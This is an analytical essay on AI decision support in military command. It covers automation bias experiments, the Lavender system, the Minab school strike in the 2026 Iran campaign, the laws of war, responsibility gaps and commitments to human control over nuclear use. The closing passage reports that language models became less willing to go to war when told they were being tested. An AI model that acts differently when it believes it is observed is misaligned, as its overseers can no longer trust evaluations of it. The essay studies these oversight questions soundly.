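The paper's summary tables give higher switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, and Kahn and colleagues don't reconcile the two sets of figures. The public's rates for AI advice (12.1%) and human advice (11.1%) add up to 23.2%, close to the table's 23%, and the cadets' two rates add up to about 13%. Kahn and colleagues probably calculated the lower figures by dividing the changes in each condition by all the rounds with advice, instead of by the rounds in that condition alone. If so, people changed their answers about twice as often as the lower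 figures imply. By either measure, the public changed their answers much more often than the cadets.

Changing an answer isn't a mistake in itself, because the advice may be right. Kahn and colleagues calculated the error rates using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice (automation bias) | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
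| Did not follow right advice (algorithm aversion) | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Followed the advice, counting only rounds where it was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The estimates in the last row are about twice those in the first because the first row also counts rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. The last row better describes the danger. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice about one time in twelve, and members of the public almost one time in five.

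The figures probably overstate aversion to the algorithm. If 702 people each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be 1,560 easy rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 in the table. So the count seems to include nearly every such round, even when the participant's first answer already agreed with the advice. Participants who were right from the start had no reason to change their answer, yet they apparently count as averse. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

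The cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is about what guessing would produce. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, but the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Neither practice scores nor knowledge of AI predicted who would follow wrong advice, so it is unclear what part of a cadet's training or character made the difference.

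The cadets weren't commanders, and fewer than half of the 529 invited took part. The public answered three years earlier, before ChatGPT made AI familiar. The task was also visual and had a correct answer, whereas a decision about extending a war may never have one. The advice was wrong about half the time, so nobody could get used to reliable advice. According to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, people make significantly more of these errors when a system is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers who have used a good system for a year may therefore do worse than the cadets.

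### NORAD, Petrov and the USS Vincennes

On 9 November 1979, a recording of a missile attack, made for an exercise, was mistakenly sent beyond the headquarters of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on the continent. American air-defence aircraft took off. According to a US diplomatic account from the time, cited by Eurasia Review, built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes. The aircraft, none of which carried nuclear weapons, returned to base, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status. The check worked because officers could compare the warning with data from satellites and radars, which would have detected real missiles but had detected none.

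On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, was supposed to pass the alert on as a confirmed attack. He had no better data than the system had, but he refused because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches, as Arab News recounts.

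Nobody can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as people often say, because his superiors would still have had to decide what to do if he had reported an attack. He told the BBC that they would not have questioned such a report. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," he said. The remark reflects poorly on the procedure, which required him to pass the alert on. His reasoning could also have failed, since an enemy might begin with a few missiles aimed at command posts.

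On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement. The US Navy's investigation suggests that some of the crew misread the system more than they distrusted it. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an attack from the air. The ship fired its missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

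NORAD's officers had less time than the crew of the Vincennes but reached the right answer. Unlike the crew, they had a second source of information and were not in a battle. Three famous incidents can't establish how often human checks succeed, because routine successes rarely become famous. But the Vincennes is strong evidence against the assumption that adding a person always makes a system safer.

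### Lavender and the Gaza war

In each of the three incidents, people had to judge a single alert, but AI targeting systems produce far more recommendations than that. Arab News reports that Israeli analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that AI systems raised this to as many as 100 a day. One system, the Gospel, recommends buildings as targets. Another, Lavender, identifies people it rates as likely members of armed groups.

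Sources disagree about how carefully people checked Lavender's output. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing interviews with intelligence officers, reported that the system had marked about 37,000 people. They also reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli army denied this, describing Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and saying that analysts examined each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on later reporting by the Washington Post, think the 20-second claim is probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had decided to require when identifying a target.

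The public evidence doesn't settle how long the checks took. But the explanation Kahn and colleagues prefer also depends heavily on the people who set the rules. Suppose commanders accept any identification with a 90% chance of being right. If the scores are accurate, a list of 37,000 names at that level would include about 3,700 people marked by mistake. The commanders would have accepted those errors before any analyst looked at a name. Analysts could then remove many of them by spending an hour on each person, but would remove none if they only confirmed that each score was above 90%.

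### The 2026 campaign against Iran

US forces struck 1,000 or more targets on the first day of the war in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds on average. Officers may have had much longer for each target, because many people worked in parallel and staffs had prepared targets beforehand. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the US total had reached 5,500 by 11 March, and that Israel had made more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. Five people familiar with the matter said both countries were using Maven.

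Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to process data. He said the tools reduced processes from hours or days to seconds. According to Arab News, he also said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Nothing in the public record contradicts that last claim, but his statement does not specify how long people had to decide or what they checked.

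One strike on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 180, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so much of what follows comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials in the inquiry told Bloomberg that two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school.

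The school stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall separated the two by 2016, according to an analysis of satellite images described in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). But the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as a military target in the data it passed to Central Command, The New York Times (2026) reported, citing people who knew the preliminary findings. An analyst had noticed and recorded some of the changes as early as 2019. The note went into a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

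The wrong label therefore came from people and old records. In March, officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Former officials blamed humans more firmly in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. As of mid-September 2026, the United States had not said whether it used AI in the strike.

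Later that month, Bloomberg's sources said that some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame. NDTV's *Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped*, also citing Bloomberg's officials, adds that the school went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. None of these sources claims that a program decided on the strike by itself.

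In July, three sources had told CNN that the targeting platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that senior officers ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If both accounts are right, some people ignored a correct warning while others were reassured by the lack of one. The second mistake is an error of omission like those Skitka and colleagues found, and the West Point experiment couldn't measure it.

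A slower staff that used the same database might also have hit the school. But the information that would have prevented the strike was easy to find. The school had its own website, and satellite images showed a playground. Checking the coordinates against the database would have repeated the error, while a short search outside the database could have exposed it. David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, with help from AI. He may well be right, but having a human decide did not protect the children at the school.

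### The argument from speed

Officers who favour more delegation accept that people make better checks when they have longer, but argue that an enemy may not give them that time. If one side's software chooses and orders an attack in seconds while the other side waits for a general to read a briefing, the slower side will keep responding to a situation that has already changed. Cooper appealed to this advantage when he spoke of deciding faster than the enemy could react. On this argument, a government that insists on a human check will lose lives, and perhaps the war, to an enemy that doesn't.

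The argument for letting a machine fire without waiting for human approval is very strong in missile defence. An anti-ship missile flying just above the waves may come over a ship's horizon 30 km away. At 750 metres a second it arrives in 40 seconds, which leaves little time to ask anyone for permission. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can therefore detect, track and fire at such a missile by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. The crew decides beforehand when the danger justifies that mode, and can turn it off.

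Even there, speed carries risks. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that operators had been trained to trust the software. Still, if a person had to approve each shot, the delay could easily let a missile sink the ship. The decision is also tactical, because it concerns only whether to stop a missile already on its way.

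A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. After detection and the call to the president, fewer than ten minutes may remain before the first impacts. NORAD's check in 1979 would have fitted into that time, with little to spare.

The pressure to decide in those minutes comes mostly from the fear of losing missiles on the ground. A country with nuclear submarines at sea can wait, because the submarines would survive and could retaliate the next day. By waiting, it would lose some of its weapons in a real attack, but a quick response to a false alarm could start a nuclear war. A country with only a few missiles, all in known places, has more reason to hurry. It could also reduce the pressure by hiding or moving the missiles, which would let it keep a person in the decision.

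Most strategic decisions take days or months. More than five months passed between Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the American-led attack. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade six days later. On the first day, many of his advisers had leaned towards an air strike. A program that produced a perfect plan for that strike within seconds would have saved Kennedy time he didn't need, and he might have used the plan. Some decisions must be made faster. The Afghan army collapsed in 11 days in 2021, so a government that took two weeks to decide on a rescue would have been too late. But even 11 days is long enough to spend several hours checking a machine's advice.

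A better version of the argument from speed is that fast operations can shorten the time for slower decisions. If software lets an enemy seize a port in an afternoon, the defending government may have to decide by evening whether to fight for it. Leaders can prepare by settling some questions beforehand, as a ship's crew does with the Phalanx. But they can't foresee every case, and a standing order to retaliate would remove the chance to find out whether the attack was an accident.

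Deadlines may also be a government's own choice. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming assault on Iran left less time to finalise the targets. The aim was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That kind of surprise requires many strikes at once, but the staff didn't have to rush the target list, because the United States chose the day the war began. A school building also doesn't move. The Chinese ship was moving, but a cargo ship at 15 knots covers only about 28 km in an hour, so spending an extra hour tracing the report to its source would probably have done little harm.

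Software can give commanders more time to think. If it cuts the preparation of an air plan from 12 hours to two, they could spend one of the ten hours saved questioning the plan. In practice, armed forces have tended to use the extra time to strike more targets, though a government could choose to use it differently.

### Remedies with some evidence behind them

The simplest remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people who used AI advice to make meals healthier. Participants had to decide before the advice appeared in one version, wait for it in another, and ask for it in a third. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding an explanation did. Participants liked the most effective designs least,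 so an army that lets its officers choose the software they like most may get less protection against wrong advice.

The West Point experiment used the same sequence, in which participants answered, saw the advice and could then revise. It had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how many errors the sequence prevented. A review by Romeo and Conti (2025), which Kahn and colleagues cite, is consistent with the meal experiment. It found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

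Accountability helps too. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in a later experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), that people made fewer errors when they knew they would have to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. An officer who expects to explain why a building was a legitimate target has a reason to search for its name. Telling users how thoroughly a system has been tested may also help. The cadets adjusted their trust to that information, but the public sample didn't, so it may not be enough on its own.

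Another method is to plant errors. Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert the image of a weapon into a picture of a real bag, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. Eurasia Review proposes a similar test for military exercises, in which organizers remove the label from a fictional report, or insert contradictory reports, and see what reaches a human and how fast the staff recovers. It also proposes that every summary carry a permanent record of its origin. With such a record, an officer could have seen at once that the report on the Chinese ship began with a chatbot. One of Bloomberg's sources said that after Minab, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. These tools could be useful, but a staff that already expected Maven to find such faults might rely on the new tools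 in the same way.

Nobody seems to have tested these methods on senior commanders who face a strategic choice, but applying them there would take little effort. Before seeing a forecast, a leader could write down the chance of success they expect and the losses they would accept. If the program then gives a very different figure, the staff can investigate that specific disagreement, usually over several days. Checking a target list this way would take far more work. With 50 analysts and 5,000 targets a day, an independent judgement on each target would have to fit into six minutes along with everything else. A force that wanted a proper check would have to employ more people or strike fewer targets.

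## Why law and command doctrine hold a person answerable

If a targeting program were so accurate that human checkers never found a mistake, an army could dismiss the checkers, but people would still have to answer for the attacks under the law of war and the army's own command doctrine.

In a democracy, voters choose a government, the government sets the aim of a war, commanders give orders to achieve it, and soldiers carry them out. Explanations pass back up this chain. The soldier can name the officer who gave the order, the officer can explain it to a minister, and the minister has to defend it in parliament. Truman could dismiss MacArthur in 1951 because it was clear that MacArthur had pressed for a wider war.

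In a hypothetical case, targeting software orders a strike on a port, and the strike brings a neutral country into a war. The minister had approved a general policy of using the software, the commander had let it issue orders under that policy, and the supplier can prove that it met its specification. Parliament can dismiss the minister, but it can't find out how anyone weighed the risk of a wider war, because nobody did. A new minister would inherit the same software. The soldiers' duty to obey is also in doubt, because it depends on the order coming from someone with lawful authority.

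Human committees can also lose track of who made a decision, and voters in a dictatorship can't remove anyone. The political argument is therefore strongest where decision-makers already answer to voters, but the legal duties apply to dictatorships as well.

### Duties of those who plan or decide on an attack

The main treaty on attack decisions is *Additional Protocol I* (1977), which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and they must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one least dangerous to civilians. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, the attack must stop.

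Because the duties cover planning, a staff officer who passes an AI recommendation to a general has obligations too. A speaker at a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) said the duty is continuous and binds anyone who has the authority and practical ability to take the precaution. Some governments have declared that parts of the duty apply only above a certain level of command, but the speaker saw no reason to read the treaty that way. An officer who sees only a label on a screen may have the authority to reject a target but hardly any ability to verify it.

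Article 57 supports making a person answer for an attack more clearly than making a person examine each target. Some lawyers argue that it prescribes an analysis without requiring a human to perform it, so a machine that did the analysis equally well could lawfully take over. This is plausible, since officers already verify targets with satellites and computers. But the duty to verify still has to belong to people, because a court can't try a program for failing to carry it out.

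### Proportionality

Article 57 also sets out the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both sides of the comparison are expectations, so a court has to consider what the commander could reasonably have foreseen as well as how many people died.

Suppose that destroying a bridge would delay an enemy brigade by a day and that a program predicts eight civilian deaths. Better software could make both estimates more accurate, but the law does not specify how many deaths a day's delay would justify. Armies do set numerical limits, and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes expected to kill about 30 civilians or more. That limit determined who had to decide, not how many deaths were excessive, so a strike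 expected to kill five civilians for a trivial military gain would still have been unlawful.

Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, argue that only human reasoning can assess proportionality. But they say algorithms can't do it "yet", which implies that engineers might fix the problem. The lack of a common measure for civilian harm and military advantage is a firmer reason to retain human judgement, because even a flawless forecast of both wouldn't supply one.

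Proportionality applies to single attacks, so a government could fight a pointless war in which every strike was proportionate. The decision to start a war is covered separately, by Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC). It defines aggression as a crime that only people able to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit. Being head of state is no defence. But the court can't try people for aggression if their country hasn't joined the treaty, and the United States, China and Russia haven't.

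### Command responsibility

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is also criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective control. This applies if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them, and if the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. Prosecutors have to prove more against a civilian superior, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

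A filing in the International Criminal Court's first case on command responsibility under Article 28 quotes the rationale that only commanders release organised violence onto the battlefield, so they must be "the critical path to controlling" it. The defendant was Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose troops had murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic. The trial judges convicted him in 2016, but an appeals chamber acquitted him in 2018, partly because they had paid too little attention to the limits on what he could do from another country. A commander's duty therefore depends on the measures within their power.

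### A strike on a warehouse

Suppose a colonel approves a strike on a warehouse that a program classifies as an ammunition depot with 92% confidence. Families who fled the fighting have been sleeping there for three weeks, and the strike kills 40 people.

If an aid agency had told the colonel about the families and he knew there was no ammunition, he intentionally attacked civilians, which is a war crime. The program's advice wouldn't excuse him, because a recommendation isn't an order. Even an order from a human superior is a defence only if the colonel had a legal duty to obey it, he didn't know it was unlawful, and it wasn't manifestly unlawful.

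Suppose instead that nobody had told him about the shelter. It was on a list in another system, the program's latest image was four months old, and a drone could have reached the warehouse in 20 minutes. He approved the strike after half a minute. He hadn't done everything feasible to verify the target, so he violated Article 57. His army could discipline him, and a national court might try him for neglect of duty.

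A conviction at the ICC would be much less likely. The court normally requires intent and knowledge. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked them, and the colonel believed he was attacking ammunition. The court's rule on proportionality is also narrower than the protocol's, since the attacker must know that the harm will be "clearly" excessive. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of Commanders* warns against confusing the two sets of duties, because a commander can violate humanitarian law without committing a war crime as the ICC defines it. Other courts may be stricter. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for a wilful attack on civilians, which could matter if the colonel knew the image was old and didn't care.

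The words "should have known" in Article 28 concern crimes by a commander's forces, so they apply to the general above the colonel, not to the colonel's own case. Suppose the general had reports that this unit was approving strikes in seconds and hitting shelters, and did nothing. The general could be guilty too if the colonel committed a war crime, but if the colonel was merely careless, there may be no crime for the general to answer for under Article 28. Article 86 of the protocol is broader, allowing penal or disciplinary responsibility when a superior had information pointing to a subordinate's *breach* and didn't take feasible measures to stop it.

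If the families had instead arrived an hour before the strike, after the colonel had studied a fresh image and questioned his intelligence officer, he would probably have broken no rule, though the same 40 people would have died. As in the strike on the school in Minab, whether a rule was broken depends on what somebody could feasibly have checked.

### The responsibility gap

If a colonel's carelessness kills 40 people, it's possible that nobody has committed a crime. Some philosophers fear that AI will make such outcomes normal. Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow argued that the programmers can't predict everything a learning machine will do, the commander can't control it, and nobody can punish it. He concluded that such weapons are unethical,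 because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any gap in responsibility comes from how institutions choose to use AI, not from the technology. A commander who delegates the execution of a task remains responsible for it. His example is a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew negligently causes a collision. The US Navy relieves her of command anyway, because she should have built a crew that could sail safely without her. Filler adds that software can record the information a commander had and the options the software rejected, often in more detail than people remember them. Such records provide evidence, but people still have to use it to hold anyone to account.

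Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, would extend the military's distinction between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing to designers and buyers. An engineer who ignored a known fault would then bear more blame than one who followed the rules. Under Article 91 of the protocol, the state is also responsible for everything members of its armed forces do and may owe compensation, even if no officer is guilty of a crime.

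These replies work better for commanders and states than for designers. Under the Rome Statute, someone who supplies the means for a crime is generally guilty of assisting it only if their purpose was to make it easier, which would exclude nearly every software engineer. In the United States, since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, military suppliers can often defeat a lawsuit over a faulty design by showing that the government approved the specification and that they warned it of the dangers they knew about.

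Relieving a captain also isn't a criminal punishment, so Filler's example doesn't close the gap in criminal law. That gap already existed when a human analyst supplied the wrong label, but AI could widen it if more people die because officers sincerely trusted a program.

The opposite danger is blaming someone who had little control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Filler describes senior leaders pushing blame downwards by claiming they lacked knowledge or control. Putting the colonel's name on every strike would make this danger worse unless he also had the time and information to refuse one.

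### Judgement before the system is used

Santoro thinks armies look for human judgement too late. In his example, soldiers in a combat zone see a white van, and intelligence has linked a threat to a vehicle of that description. If they fire too readily they will kill civilians, if they hesitate they may let a bomber through, and nobody can eliminate both errors. Santoro argues that political and military leaders should decide beforehand how to balance these risks and build that balance into the system, instead of leaving it to a tired operator. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, without trying to correct individual decisions under fire.

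An example with invented numbers shows the choice leaders would face. Suppose 1,000 white vans pass a checkpoint and 20 carry explosives. With a low threshold, the program flags 18 of the 20, but also 5% of the 980 harmless vans, or 49. With a high threshold, it flags only 12 of the 20, but just 0.5% of the harmless vans, or about five. Raising the threshold therefore spares about 44 innocent drivers and their passengers and lets six more vans with explosives through. Analysts can use data to measure this trade-off, but somebody has to decide whether to accept it, and leaders can answer for that decision if they make it openly.

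This account is persuasive for decisions that recur often and have to be made within seconds, but it doesn't replace the duties in Article 57. Good average results over 1,000 vans don't excuse an attack on a van that an officer can see is full of children. In *Controlling Command*, Giordano and Annett (2026) want oversight throughout design and use, which fits the law better than concentrating it at the design stage.

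Strategic decisions are harder to settle in advance because leaders may not foresee the circumstances. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers agreed that if a Soviet missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane, the air force would attack the site that fired it. On 27 October 1962 a missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. A system that carried out the agreed policy would have bombed the site, but Kennedy held back the attack. He was close to a settlement with Khrushchev, which hadn't been the case when his advisers made the plan, and Soviet officers in Cuba had in fact fired without Moscow's permission.

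Santoro asks why one person under extreme pressure would do better in a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data. That is a fair question about the van, but Kennedy had hours, a room full of advisers and a way to contact his opponent. He could also change his goals, whereas a threshold set the week before would stay fixed. Designers could program a system to return unforeseen cases to a person, but it would first have to detect that a case was unforeseen.

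### Intent, trust and orders to risk death

Armed forces have their own method for unforeseen cases, which NATO doctrine calls mission command. The US Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) lists seven principles for it: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Commander's intent is a statement of an operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at the end of it. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge until noon so that a retreating division can cross. If the last truck crosses at ten, she can withdraw, because she knows what the order was for.

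Understanding intent isn't a safe reason to prefer people, because a language model that knew the purpose might also recommend leaving at ten. The relationship between general and lieutenant is harder to reproduce. The general can delegate authority but remains responsible for the outcome. The lieutenant answers for how she uses her freedom and must refuse a plainly criminal order. He trusts her partly because she has something to lose, and she takes risks partly because she expects him to support her after an honest mistake. A commander can rely on a well-tested program, but it has no career to lose and no conscience.

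Mutual trust matters most when an order may kill the people who receive it. The British general John Hackett wrote that soldiers accept "unlimited liability", because they may have to obey a lawful order that will probably kill them. Many officers believe that in return soldiers are owed a commander who has weighed their lives against the purpose of the order and can explain the choice to them or their families. A printout showing that the plan had the lowest expected losses would give them a reason, but nobody would have taken responsibility for accepting it.

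Soldiers might reasonably prefer a machine's plan that kills 20 of them to a general's plan that kills 40. Filler similarly argues that a commander who rejects a more precise AI tool merely to feel morally safe is accepting avoidable deaths. But the general can adopt the machine's plan and still answer for it, provided he understands what it sacrifices and is prepared to defend it. This reason for human authority allows a great deal of automation, but it doesn't allow a commander to sign a plan that nobody has understood.

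### Nuclear weapons

Governments limit who can order the use of nuclear weapons more strictly than they do for any other military decision. In the United States, only the president can order it, after hearing whatever advice time allows. A mistake could destroy the voters, parliament and courts that would otherwise hold a leader to account. Even this rule has had exceptions. In 1950 General Curtis LeMay, who led the American bomber force, secretly arranged to take control of the bombs if a nuclear attack cut him off from the president. He would have acted without the president, but a person would still have made the decision.

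On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters this was the first time the two countries had made this statement, according to a transcript from the American Presidency Project. Dawn's *Xi says China ready to work with Trump administration for ‘smooth transition’* reports that China's official summary echoed it. The joint affirmation is a political statement, not a treaty, and has no procedure for checking compliance.

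The United States, Britain and France had made a more detailed commitment in 2022, promising human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. An American delegate reaffirmed this in October 2025 and explicitly included decisions to *end* nuclear use. In February 2026 a Pentagon official stated the policy more narrowly, promising a human in the loop on whether to use the weapons. Congress also endorsed human control in its defence act for 2025, but under the heading "Sense of Congress", which normally expresses an opinion without creating a legal duty.

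Trump and Xi reached a further understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency quoted Xi more generally on keeping AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The two leaders and Vladimir Putin also declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (Anews, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). Udinmwen notes that neither government has explained how the understanding on AI will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

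| Statement | What it reserves for people | AI in warning and advice |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Partly covered, but "critical" has no definition |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not mentioned |
| Pentagon official, February 2026 | The decision whether to use nuclear weapons | Not mentioned |
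| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Starting a major military operation | Not mentioned |

The Shenzhen understanding covers far more operations than the 2024 statement, but its term "involved" is weaker than the earlier "control". Bessent's account doesn't mention nuclear use separately or indicate whether Trump renewed Biden's agreement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds that governments readily reject the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons by itself, but haven't formally committed to ruling it out. Wider nuclear arms negotiations are also going badly. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and talks between Washington and Beijing had already stalled in 2024.

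None of these statements would prevent a program from reading satellite data, warning of an attack and ranking the president's options. In its 2022 policy on military AI, Britain promises human political control of its nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems, which implies there may be some. The Western wording on "informing" decisions comes closest to a limit, but a government could claim to meet it by having an officer read out the program's conclusion.

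The wording matters because the chance that a warning is real depends on the circumstances. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 9% chance of being real. If a crisis has raised the daily risk to one in 100, the same alarm has a 99% chance of being real. The difference comes entirely from someone's estimate of the political situation, and Petrov used similar reasoning in 1983.

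If a program reports a "99% probability of attack" and a president accepts the figure and orders retaliation, the president would have made the decision personally, as all four statements require, but the program would have made the estimate behind it. To bring warning under human control as well, governments would have to agree that an officer sees the sensor data and the assumed risk separately and has the authority to reject the estimate the program makes from them.

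## The dispute over meaningful human control

Governments have promised human "control" over nuclear weapons and human involvement in major operations, but they haven't defined either term. Most attempts to define them concern conventional weapons. Article 36, a small British campaign group, called on governments in 2013 to keep "meaningful human control" over individual attacks by autonomous weapons.

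Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained what "meaningful" meant in a 2016 paper for Article 36. They argued that few people would accept a machine that uses force without human control, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without knowing what they are firing at, doesn't have much control either. They therefore wanted weapons to be predictable, reliable and transparent, and users to understand the technology, the surroundings and the outcome they were seeking. They also wanted someone to be able to intervene in time and to be accountable for the result.

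The American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned in 2015 against defining meaningful human control so strictly that ordinary weapons would not qualify. Bomber crews in the Second World War often missed by a mile or more, while a modern self-guided missile may hit the right building. Their definition requires operators to make informed and conscious decisions, know enough about the target and the weapon to judge whether the attack is lawful, and use a tested weapon that they have trained on.

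The roboticist Noel Sharkey paid more attention to who picks the target. He favoured having a person deliberate before choosing one, and rejected arrangements in which a program picks the target and a person merely approves it, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestions. He thought it might be acceptable for a program to offer a list of targets if the person choosing from it really deliberates. A commander who receives three AI-written courses of action is in roughly the same position as a person choosing from such a list.

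None of these definitions specifies how much time or understanding is enough. This vagueness has helped the phrase spread, because governments that disagree about particular weapons can all support it, but it also makes the phrase hard to apply.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more exact account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), building on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Roughly, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. A driver who hits a cyclist during an unforeseeable seizure isn't responsible, because no reason could have changed what his arms did.

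Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control of machines. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. *Tracing* means that its actions lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do, what its effects may be, and that others may rightly hold them responsible.

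Suppose a general asks a program for a plan to retake a coastal province and approves the result. The government wants to restore the border, keep a neutral neighbour out of the war and leave the province fit to live in. The plan takes 40 days. It destroys two power stations in the first week and closes a harbour the neighbour uses to import grain.

The staff can test tracking by changing a reason and running the program again. If they add that ceasefire talks will open on day 20, the new plan should postpone any action that can't be undone, such as destroying the power stations. If the program returns the same plan, it isn't responding to the government's reasons. The staff can test its response to facts in the same way, for example by adding 30,000 displaced people to the valley where the army would cross the river.

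A plan may also change when it shouldn't. As described earlier, telling language models that they were being tested made them less willing to go to war, although this gave them no reason for or against war. A planning program with the same weakness might pass the test with the ceasefire talks and still change its plan because an officer worded the request differently.

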